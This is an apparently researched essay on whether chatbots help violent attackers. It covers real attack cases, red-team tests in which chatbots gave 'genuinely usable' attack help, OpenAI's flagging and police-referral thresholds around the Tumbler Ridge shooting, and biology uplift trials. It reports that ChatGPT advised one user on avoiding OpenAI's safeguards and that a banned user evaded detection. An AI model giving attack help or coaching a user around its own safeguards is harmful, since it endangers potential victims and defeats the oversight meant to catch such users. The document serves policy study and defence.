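According to the Slovak report *Kanadská polícia prekazila plánovaný útok na školu, upozornila naň FBI* (Teraz.sk, 2026), a police spokesman said that the suspect sympathised with neo-Nazi ideology and had threatened Muslims, Haitians and LGBTQ people. The threats appeared on the messaging service Telegram, according to *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI* (Rowe, 2026). Prosecutors had not yet charged him, and he was due to appear in youth court that afternoon.

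How we should read this case depends largely on what the FBI saw first. If it saw the threats on Telegram, the suspect gave himself away by telling people on the internet, as many right-wing lone attackers did before chatbots. If an AI company alerted the FBI to his conversations, the case is an example of AI use leaving a trace that somebody acted on in time. ICCT noted in late October that details of the case were still concealed.

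The arrest also doesn't show how close he was to an attack, or whether he would have carried one out. The few weeks between the FBI's intelligence and the arrest measure how long the police took to respond, not how long the suspect had been planning.

### Saved time, a missing helper or another way to search

The Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Montreal cases differ in how much the public knows about when AI was used. The May 2025 stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, is an example with a longer timeline.

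| Case | Reported use of AI | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Research on explosives and tactics | In the days before | Attacker dead, seven people slightly injured |
| Palm Springs | Research on explosives | Nearly four months before | Attacker dead, four people injured |
| Pirkkala | Planning, and allegedly a manifesto | Over six months | Three pupils stabbed |
| Montreal | Alleged use in planning | Not disclosed | Arrest before any attack |

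None of these cases shows that AI made a plot shorter. According to Varga, the 16-year-old attacker in Pirkkala used ChatGPT over six months of preparation, which is longer than the median of 108 days in Smith and colleagues' study of American plots. The comparison is rough because a school stabbing in Finland differs from most of the plots in that study, but the case shows that an attacker with a chatbot can still take a long time. A stabbing requires little technical learning, so he probably didn't take six months because he lacked information.

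To conclude that AI saved time, a researcher would need to know when a plotter started, how long each step took and how long similar plotters took without AI. Police statements seldom include the start date or the length of each step. ICCT's dozen cases would be too few for a reliable comparison with plotters who didn't use AI, because planning times already ranged from days to years before AI.

The evidence that AI replaces helpers is no better. The Palm Springs attacker allegedly had an accomplice. The perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in February 2026 had also used ChatGPT. American authorities allege that a man in Washington state was in contact with her for six months before the shooting and did not report her plans, as Associated Press' *Washington man conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026) reports. If the allegations are true, both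 attackers confided in a person even though they used a chatbot. Livelsberger apparently had no accomplice, but nothing suggests that he would have looked for one without ChatGPT.

Other cases from the time support the simplest reading of the Las Vegas case, that the chatbot served as a search engine. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found no public case in which generative AI had clearly given terrorists a capability or technique that would otherwise have been hard to obtain, and described their use of it as largely ad hoc and experimental. The review appeared in September 2025, before the Montreal arrest and the evidence from 2026.

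Varga is more worried about detection. In nearly every case he examined from 2025 and early 2026, he writes, existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the attacker's use of AI. Varga founded a company whose product monitors conversations between people and AI, so he has a commercial interest in this gap. His observation is still plausible, because intelligence agencies that watch extremist forums do not normally see private chats.

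A chat that defenders can't see makes a plot harder to detect only if it replaces something they could have learned about, such as a conversation with a person who might have gone to the police. Reading a manual at home was also invisible to them, so using a chatbot instead doesn't make the plot harder to detect.

Varga argues that friends, relatives and colleagues often push back when somebody voices an extreme grievance, while chatbots tend to agree with their users. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021, exchanged about five thousand messages with his chatbot companion. If people like him confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, what they reveal about their plans reaches a company's servers but nobody who knows them. In Gill and colleagues' study of lone attackers, 64% had told family or friends of their intentions, so even a modest shift of this kind could matter.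 The few public cases can't show whether this shift is happening, and the alleged confidant in the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that people can confide in both a chatbot and a friend.

### What tests of chatbots measure

Because real cases are rare, several organisations have tested chatbots by posing as would-be attackers and counting how often they got help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran one such test with the broadcaster CNN and published the results in March 2026. Testers posing as 13-year-olds put nine violent scenarios to ten chatbots and collected 720 responses, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Eight of the ten chatbots gave actionable help.

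In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, published a larger test of 27 models. It sent them more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, the German broadcaster DW reported. Open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request.

The 32% is a share of responses, although ICCT and the summary at the top of *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a republished DW article, describe it as a third of the models. If a third of the models always helped and the rest never did, regulators could concentrate on a few careless companies, but the problem would be general if every model helped a third of the time. Tech Against Terrorism later counted models instead and found that three in five failed its safety test, according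 to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This does not contradict the earlier result, because a model can fail such a test while still refusing many requests.

The rates are also weak evidence about change over time. Kempkey and colleagues cite a test from the summer of 2023 in which five platforms gave relevant answers to 30% of requests about attack planning, close to the 32% of 2026. But the two tests used different requests, models and standards for a useful answer.

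Suppose that a chatbot does give a tester a usable answer. The answer still might not make an attack faster, for several reasons.

Testers usually don't compare a chatbot's answers with what an ordinary search would have found, so their tests measure its willingness to answer and not its uplift. A chatbot that refuses the most alarming requests could still provide some uplift by explaining ordinary subjects well.

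The people who judge the answers are also experts, while those who would have to use them may be novices. A novice might misunderstand correct advice that an expert would recognise at a glance, or fail to notice a mistake. To find out whether an answer helps novices, researchers have to watch them attempt the task, which they can't do for bombings and shootings.

Even with perfect advice, a plotter still has to obtain the means, prepare them and reach the target without being stopped. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that chatbots can turn a vague impulse into a usable plan "within minutes," according to ASIS International. He may be right about the planning, but in the invented example from the start, even instant learning would lower the chance of interception only from 60% to 55%.

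The tests could also underestimate the danger. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, so a determined person may get help more often than the 32% figure suggests. A test of single questions also doesn't measure the value of a long conversation, which plotters seem to like about chatbots.

None of the published rates measures whether a company noticed the conversation, which matters at least as much for interception as the chatbot's answer. A company could report a user whose question its chatbot answered, or do nothing about a user whose question it refused. If a plotter is refused and goes back to a search engine, and nobody reads the chat, the police are no better informed.

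### Does AI change what terrorists can do?

Kempkey and colleagues make the clearest argument that AI gives a lone attacker something new. They argue that it combines "the adaptability of human guidance with the operational security of working alone." A bomb-making manual cannot answer follow-up questions or adapt its advice to the reader's circumstances. A human mentor can, but every conversation with one might expose the plot to an informant or to surveillance.

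DW's article compares chatbots with members of Islamic State whom researchers called virtual planners, who coached lone attackers in other countries through messaging apps a decade ago. Relying on a planner put an attacker at risk, because an intelligence agency that was watching the planner could discover everyone the planner was coaching. A chatbot can offer some of the same coaching without linking the attacker to a planner, but it can't offer membership of a movement, which was part of what the planners provided.

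Kempkey and colleagues conclude from this argument that there is a "realistic possibility" that AI will increase the number of attempted attacks in the near term, and they give the same rating to an increase in the share that succeed. On the British government's scale for such phrases, that means a chance of roughly 40 to 50%. They consider an increase in the severity of attacks unlikely for now. These estimates count any increase, however small. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence that AI improved the outcome of any attack in 2025.

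The sceptical article from the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, published in May 2026, draws on much the same evidence but finds gains in efficiency and little sign of greater operational capability. It points out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and familiar methods to sophisticated ones. This fits the recent European record. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, showing that the most common methods in 2024 were arson, bombing, stabbing and shooting, and a stabbing requires little technical advice.

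The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about why decades of freely available manuals did not produce a wave of sophisticated attacks. One possible reason is that a manual could not answer its readers' questions, an obstacle that a chatbot would remove. The other is that it is hard to obtain materials, work with them and stay unnoticed, in which case better explanations will help only a little. Kempkey and colleagues themselves favour the second reason for the past, which is why they expect larger effects only from future AI systems that can carry out tasks as well as give advice.

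The best evidence for a change in capability comes from a war zone. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, studied AI use by Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, drawing on interviews with its militants. According to ICCT, they said they used chatbots a great deal, including to improve their weapons and tactics. Juelich's later article, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. This counts against an observation, reported in the West Point article, that jihadis had no need for generative AI and so did not seem to be using it.

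A Small Wars Journal review of the research (2026) is more cautious. It describes the possible uplift as limited to planning attacks and solving problems that arise, and notes that Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations. Interviews also show what militants believe helped them, which may not be what actually helped.

Boko Haram's experience may not apply to a lone plotter in Montreal or Las Vegas. The group already has weapons, experienced fighters and places to train, so its members can try a chatbot's suggestion and ask again if it fails. A lone plotter in a city risks discovery with each attempt. This suggests that AI advice most helps people who already have the other things an attack requires. The interception window is also less relevant to an armed group openly at war with the state.

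Capability is only part of the problem for plots that the police might still stop. An attacker who no longer has to ask anyone for advice is harder to catch, even if he is no more capable than before. Kempkey and colleagues' claim about working alone is partly about this lower risk of being noticed. It holds fully only for open-weight models, since OpenAI may see what a user asks ChatGPT.

The older cases give a rough limit to how much AI could reduce plotters' exposure. In 15 of the 86 American plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came from the plotter's search for help or for a group. If a chatbot had made all those searches unnecessary and no other clue had appeared, the authorities would have stopped 53 plots instead of 68, or 62% instead of 79%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some of those plotters wanted weapons, money or comrades, and a chatbot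 could have given them only advice.

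## An account flagged eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school and injured about two dozen other people before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the shooting as one of the worst in Canadian history.

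Like the attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, she had used a chatbot, but this time the company behind it had noticed. Less than two weeks after the attack, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. The case therefore shows what can happen when someone notices an attacker's AI use early enough to act on it.

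### From the flag to the attack

Most of what is known about the sequence of events comes from OpenAI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police on the company's own initiative. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because, in O'Leary's words, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

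Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who came back failed to detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

The shooting came 225 to 254 days after the ban, depending on which day in June OpenAI acted. That is more than twice the median length of the American plots that Smith and colleagues dated. A warning at the time of the ban would have given police far more than the ten or even 25 days they might have needed to respond.

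But she may not have been planning an attack in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a news site's summary of other outlets' reporting and a court order. At that point the scenarios may have been fantasies. The man in Washington state who allegedly knew of her plans was in contact with her from about August, six months before the shooting. If she decided on the attack only after June, OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that the chats contained no plan. The chats would still have been a warning about her that remained relevant for months.

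A referral might not have prevented the shooting, but without one, police in British Columbia had no chance to try. They would have had to find Van Rootselaar, judge how serious she was and have a lawful way to intervene, possibly months before she took any step outside the chats. They might also have done nothing, as the Norwegian security service did when it had Breivik's name on a list.

The invented example from the start left out this kind of failure by assuming that every plotter the chatbot company noticed was stopped. On that assumption, monitoring the chats raised the chance of stopping a 61-day plot from 56% to 67%. If the company tells the police about only one in five of the plotters it notices, monitoring raises the chance only to 58%.

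A ban takes away whatever help the chatbot was giving, at least until the user opens another account or switches to another company's chatbot. But it doesn't alert anyone who could visit the user, and it closes the account through which the company could see what the user was writing. After June 2025, OpenAI no longer knew that Van Rootselaar was a customer.

### The threshold for telling the police

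OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company now handles such accounts. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases then get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

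An earlier OpenAI post described a similar rule. According to Gizmodo, it allowed human reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others.

The word "imminent" in this rule is a problem for interception. The shooting was more than seven months away in June 2025, so even a reviewer who knew the date could not have called it imminent. A company that applies such a rule strictly will not report the earliest warnings, which give police the most time to act. People who guard nuclear sites, by contrast, count only the detections that come early enough for a response.

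There are still good reasons for the rule. Early warnings tend to be vague, and OpenAI points out that people discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are writing fiction, following the news or angry about something. A visit from armed police can harm someone who was never going to hurt anyone. O'Leary also mentions the privacy of the vast majority of users, who have done nothing wrong but have their conversations scanned by the same systems.

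By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier. Its reviewers could now identify a potential risk of imminent violence even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

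This is a large concession, because only OpenAI's way of judging the account had changed. It is also easier to make after the shooting, because anyone who reads those chats now knows what happened, and the vague parts look less vague. A better test would give reviewers a mix of old cases without telling them which users had gone on to attack, and count how many of the users who didn't attack they would also refer.

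OpenAI also kept the requirement of imminence, which was still in its April post, but it changed how much a user has to reveal before a reviewer can conclude that violence may be close. A person who is plainly dangerous but not planning to act soon could still fall below the threshold.

If OpenAI began work on its new criteria several months before 26 February, it began before the shooting. The company could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violent content, which would have meant reviewing far less material than all of ChatGPT's conversations. O'Leary's statement covers only newly discovered accounts, and she did not promise in her letter to review closed cases. She did promise direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the automated systems raise a flag.

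### The dispute in court

Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it had "zero tolerance" for the use of its tools in violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. The province also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

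The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for gun violence and attack planning, and that an internal safety team found the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended a referral to police. They allege that company leaders vetoed the referral and deactivated the account (Claims Journal, 2026).

The September complaints also allege that the veto came from the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, and that Altman ratified it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

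OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations considerations played a part. In the passages that Bond quotes, Kwon did not address whether any investigator had recommended a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees debated alerting the police and decided against it, which is consistent with both sides' accounts.

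What should change depends on who is right. If executives overruled investigators who had judged the threat credible, looser criteria would not have helped, and the remedy would be to let the investigators decide. If reviewers applied the criteria honestly and the account fell short, the criteria were at fault, and OpenAI has since revised them. Requiring companies to report violent threats would apply in both cases. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues for such a requirement because at present the people overseeing the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it."

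OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's conduct in a motion to dismiss reported in early December. The company said the chatbot had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny notes that Mother Jones magazine found ChatGPT had also advised her on avoiding OpenAI's safeguards.

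A count of refusals doesn't show how many other requests the chatbot answered. If many of the 1,800 refusals concerned violence, the figure is awkward for OpenAI, because its software had already detected a problem each time it refused.

OpenAI also told the court in the motion that, after a run of guarded answers, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked ChatGPT's newer updates and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI was responding to a claim about updates from the autumn of 2025. It had banned her first account by then, so she was presumably writing from the second. If so, ChatGPT was giving guarded answers to a user whom OpenAI had banned for violent content, while nobody at the company knew she had returned. Those answers may have limited the help she got, but they also seem to have led her to another model, where OpenAI could see even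 less of what she was doing.

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It says it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. California's courts recognised this kind of duty for therapists in the 1970s, in the *Tarasoff* case.

The comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI in some ways. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge their statements, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users whom its staff have never met. O'Leary's emphasis on users who don't mention a target also suggests that the June chats may not have named a victim. But OpenAI had built a system to look for dangerous users, employed people to assess them and made rules for when to call the police. The plaintiffs can reasonably ask whether a company that takes on this job has to do it with care.

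OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had read some of the conversations and banned the account over them.

A ruling could change what companies do with such warnings. If the courts hold a company liable only for threats it noticed, it can reduce its liability by monitoring less. If they hold it liable for every threat it misses, it may report almost everything to the police, creating the kind of backlog that Feinstein and Kaplan describe. If they find no duty, companies will still set their own policies on when to refer threats, and OpenAI, which has already changed its policy once, could do so again.

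OpenAI had earlier tried to end the cases in a different way, arguing in September that they belonged in British Columbia because they involve the local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It suits OpenAI to draw attention to other institutions, but people there might have noticed or stopped Van Rootselaar, and a chatbot company's records can't show what they knew. The province's own decision to sue in California weakened OpenAI's argument somewhat.

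More evidence may soon be public. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations confidential. Her order covers complaints and legal briefs that draw on the chats, but the parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes the order more broadly, as releasing the records with most redactions removed.

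One part of the ruling could affect future referrals. OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when communications companies may disclose their users' messages, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten life, so if it did apply, OpenAI would have a legal reason to wait until danger looked imminent. OpenAI has more freedom to report a worrying user early if the Act doesn't apply.

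### Chats that did reach the police

Companies have passed on other conversations, and the results show what a referral can and can't achieve.

In a Florida case reported in August 2026, a 25-year-old investment bank analyst described to ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the messages and the information reached the FBI, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026). The FBI brought in local investigators, who said he had also been stalking her, phoning from different numbers and contacting her through social media. He pleaded guilty. The court gave him an eight-year sentence without prison, barred him from contacting her or owning weapons, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

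Police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man on 18 October 2026 after Interpol flagged his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had allegedly written that he would go to a nearby shopping centre "right now" and shoot children at a childcare centre. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if the court released him. His lawyer said that the man had no criminal record and that there was "no weight behind" the words. The lawyer called them a stress-induced diatribe that followed his client's attempt to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. The court kept the man in custody for a mental health assessment.

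Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil after a longer series of chats. The authorities allege that he used ChatGPT for two months to discuss attacking the police and killing his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

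| Case | What the user reportedly wrote | How the police heard | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Scenarios involving gun violence | No referral | Eight people killed |
| Florida | Detailed plan to kill a former girlfriend | OpenAI, then the FBI | Guilty plea, no prison |
| Brazil | Plans to kill his son and attack police | OpenAI, then the FBI and Brazil's justice ministry | 54 days in custody, denies guilt |
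| Sydney | Threat to shoot children at a childcare centre | Interpol | In custody, lawyer says it was an outburst |

The Florida case is the clearest success. The user had a particular victim in mind, as in the therapist's case that OpenAI says differs from its own, and investigators could check the chats against what he had done elsewhere. Still, nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

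The Sydney case is much harder to judge. The charge is using a phone or internet service to menace, harass or offend, so it concerns the message itself, and a conviction would not establish that the defendant meant to shoot anybody.

His alleged words would have met almost any test of imminence, since they gave a place and a time. If his lawyer is right, they were also empty. OpenAI did not think Van Rootselaar's chats showed an imminent threat, and she went on to kill eight people. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but they show how much a test of imminence depends on a person's phrasing. If the Sydney man had meant "right now" literally, a warning sent through an international police organisation would probably have arrived too late.

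Such indirect routes are common when the company and the user are in different countries. The Brazilian warning went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to a ministry, before reaching anyone who could make an arrest. The direct contacts that O'Leary promised Canada would remove some of these steps. The time saved would have made little difference over eight months, but it could determine whether an attack is stopped when a user intends to act within days.

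The complaint from the Brazilian farmer's lawyer deserves attention whether or not his client is guilty. A user's messages can read differently without the chatbot's replies, for instance if the two were writing a story together or if the chatbot was encouraging the user. Police who receive only the user's messages will find it harder to tell a plan from a fantasy and will take longer to do so.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

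On 30 October 2026, OpenAI gave its first indication of how often it contacts the police. Its post *Community safety report and new protections for teens* reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or a little over two a day. The company said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

As evidence, the post links to news reports of the Brazilian case and of a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which is probably the Florida one. Rijo notes that the Brazilian farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI's referral therefore came before the third quarter began and isn't one of the 200, though it may well show that referrals can work.

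Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the post doesn't break the figure down by country or result or give a total for an earlier quarter, and outsiders can't check the figure. Without an earlier total, we can't tell whether the looser criteria have led OpenAI to report more people. The company also didn't disclose how many accounts it banned for violence without telling the police, as happened with Van Rootselaar's.

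The biggest unknown is how many of the referrals were justified. Counting arrests wouldn't settle this, because the man arrested in Sydney could have been planning a massacre or just having a bad day. When a referral leads only to a conversation at someone's door, the police may never learn whether they prevented a murder or frightened a harmless person. OpenAI could still find out and publish how many of the users it referred were identified by police, how many the police already had reason to worry about, and how many cases they closed at once. It could also check whether users it reviewed but didn't refer later hurt anyone.

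OpenAI regularly publishes counts of its other dealings with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of its police referrals. American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise known images automatically. No comparable federal duty covers threats of violence, and recognising a real threat takes judgement.

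Governments made only 28 emergency requests for OpenAI's user data in the same six months. The periods differ, but OpenAI evidently volunteers warnings far more often than the authorities make emergency requests. That makes sense, since the police can't request the chats of somebody they have never heard of. With a user like Van Rootselaar, whether the police learn of the chats depends almost entirely on the company's decision.

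The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027 and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing what happened to the people it referred.

The October post also announced measures short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat limits the help a would-be attacker gets, but it makes interception more likely only if a person at OpenAI then looks at the account. Van Rootselaar's reported reaction to guarded answers also suggests that some users will leave.

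*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has also alerted parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. Parents can act on a much weaker suspicion than the police can, and may know things about their child that no reviewer could learn from the chats. But the alerts go only to parents who have linked their account to their child's.

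## What AI added for novices in biology trials

Uplift trials can show more clearly than real cases how much difference a chatbot makes. Several concern biology, where AI developers worry that a chatbot could give an untrained person help that used to require a trained colleague.

### How an uplift trial works

In most of these trials, the control group has the internet and the other group has AI as well. If the organisers assign people at random, the groups should be about equally able, and a difference in results too large to be chance is probably due to the AI. Graders should not know who used the AI.

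The choice of task matters as much as the comparison. Much of laboratory work depends on tacit skill, practical know-how that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. A person can read ten bread recipes and still not know when the dough feels right. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that in biology the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill, not knowledge. If so, a chatbot could greatly improve a novice's written answers without making the novice much better at laboratory work.

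### The Active Site trial

The largest hands-on laboratory test took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people whom the research organisation Active Site recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

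A statistician randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory work. They received a goal for each task, had to work out how to reach it, and could try as often as they liked.

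The five tasks used harmless materials. Three of them, the core tasks, represented the main stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Task | Succeeded with internet alone | Succeeded with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measuring | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
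| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. But it did slightly worse at completing all three core tasks, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance as the main outcome. Four of its 77 members succeeded, compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet.

The P value for that comparison was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The P value is not the probability that AI made no difference.

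Only nine people finished, too few to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more novices to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, but good evidence against the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would finish.

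### Progress on the intermediate steps

Completion rates are a crude measure when hardly anyone finishes, because someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided every task except basic measuring into smaller steps, 22 in all, and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step than of the group without AI.

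That result is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead at every later step. The first step in each task was also just the participant's own report of having started.

To allow for chance, Hong and colleagues estimated for each task the probability that AI had helped people get further. These posterior probabilities, which combine an assumption made beforehand with the data, ranged from 81% on the task with the weakest evidence to 96% on the task with the strongest.

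The 96% posterior probability that AI helps covers any benefit, however small. To estimate the size of the benefit, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task like these by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

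An attack has several steps, so a factor of 1.4 could compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent steps by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. But the steps in this trial were not independent. Multiplying the control group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, whereas 6.6% of the group completed all three. Success was concentrated in a few capable people, partly because nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells. For such people, a small improvement at each step would not compound so simply.

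The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants never had to order synthetic DNA, whose suppliers may check the buyer. Participants also did not have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. The success rates in both groups are therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve alone.

However, one of the trial's authors notes in a commentary published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that people may get more out of AI once they have had more time to learn to use it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone may not have helped.

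Neither group could ask a person for advice, because Active Site blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post in online forums. The trial therefore compared AI with websites rather than with a human helper. Whether AI can replace a helper matters more for interception than whether it beats a search engine, because looking for a helper is one of the main ways plotters reveal themselves. Testing this directly would require a third group with an experienced biologist to consult. But about 95% of the AI users failed to complete the core tasks, which suggests that in 2025 a novice who needed an experienced colleague would still have needed one even with AI.

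### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller test at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The task was common and took three days, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet finished, compared with three of the five with AI. After two attempts, three people in the internet group and four in the AI group had finished. A final test confirmed that two people in the internet group and three in the AI group had the right product.

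These numbers are too small to show much. Even the gap on the first attempt, which looks large, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say it could not produce statistically significant results. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the internet group had some human help that a lone attacker would lack.

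The observers' findings are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, people used a version of ChatGPT with image and voice features, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The later model mostly avoided this mistake, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed them down.

### Four times as accurate on a screen

The benefit from AI was much larger on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models and compare the answers.

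Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Their interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large improvement, but novices with AI were wrong more than four times in five.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On most sets, the best AI model alone did better than novices using AI, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could have given them.

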